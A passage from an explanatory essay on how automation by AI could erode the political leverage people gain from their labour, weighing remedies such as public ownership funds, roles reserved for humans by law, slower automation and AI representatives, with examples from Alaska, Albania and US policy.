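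Marienthal was also very poor, and its people had lost jobs that others still had, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty and shame. In a rich society where nobody worked, unemployment would carry less stigma, and people would probably find other ways to earn respect. Retired people often do this already, though they can usually look back on a career.

The case for work is stronger when it concerns power. A job gives a person colleagues to organise with and work she can refuse to do. A chess club also gives her people to organise with, but its members can't put pressure on outsiders by refusing to play. Aristocrats had great power without doing paid work, but they had land and often armed men instead. People in Danaher's utopia would need another source of leverage, because whoever ran the machines could change the utopia's rules or shut it down.

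### Replacing the power that comes from labour

Proposed remedies target different premises, so a remedy can succeed at its own aim and still leave the rest of the argument intact.

| Remedy | Premise | How it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of AI companies | 1 | People have income and a say without jobs | The government could take both away |
| Human roles reserved by law | 2 | The government still needs people to cooperate | The roles could become ceremonial |
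| Slower automation | 3 | People have longer to change their institutions | Rivals might not slow down |
| AI representatives for citizens | 4 | People can defend their interests in politics | Richer organisations can buy more |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one of the most concrete ownership proposals in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years. No country has adopted the plan.

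The United States has taken a smaller step. Under the 2025 tax act, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, invested in funds that own shares in US companies. At a return of 7 percent a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The accounts could introduce many families to owning shares, but that sum is far too little to replace a wage.

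Income from shares doesn't necessarily come with control. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A fund meant to preserve people's power would need to use its votes, and citizens would need a way to influence how it used them.

A government can also cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2025 each received $1,000. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against him at the next election. Payments from an AI fund would likewise be safest if voters could still remove the people in charge of it.

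Reserving some roles for humans would keep governments dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting how much AI can do alone in some areas. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Albania moved in the other direction in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would end corruption in government contracts.

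Albania's reason is serious, because people in reserved roles can take bribes, make mistakes and work slowly. So it makes sense to reserve only the roles in which a refusal protects the public, not every government job. Juries are a good model. Professional judges might decide some cases more accurately, but in many countries the state can't convict someone of a serious crime unless a group of ordinary citizens agrees. Similarly, a law could allow only human police officers to make arrests at protests, so that a government planning to arrest thousands of peaceful opponents would still have to persuade thousands of people to do it.

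These roles would protect the public only if the people in them could refuse in practice. Like the manager who reviews dismissals, a police officer would need information from somewhere other than the AI. She would also need legal protection if she refused, and enough colleagues that the government couldn't easily replace them all. Competition would also put pressure on governments to drop the rule, because a government that used machines instead could act faster and pay fewer salaries.

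Slowing automation would give people time to build other protections. If the change took twenty years instead of five, American voters would have five presidential elections in which to respond, instead of one or two. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of the money to support human participation in important parts of the economy. But people would also wait longer for whatever benefits automation brought, including new medical treatments.

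Most prominent calls for a slowdown have concerned developing AI rather than using it in workplaces. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. OpenAI has since shelved a model over safety, but that doesn't show any company would wait to protect people's jobs or political influence.

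Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues in December 2025, when he called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A national moratorium would have the same weaknesses as a tax on computing power, because companies could build in other countries and it would restrict AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them.

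Drago and Laine would rather change which technologies arrive first. They want developers to build AI that makes people more capable, then AI that answers to individual users, while governments become more responsive to the public. They also want technical defences against AI catastrophes, because fear of them gives governments a reason to concentrate control. This would keep people's labour valuable for longer, but a human partner's contribution can disappear as machines improve, as happened in chess. The extra time would be most useful if people spent it settling who will own and control the machines. Norway took 27 years to go from finding its first large oil field in 1969 to making the first deposit in its oil fund in 1996, and a country that becomes dependent on AI revenue may not have that long to decide what to do with it.
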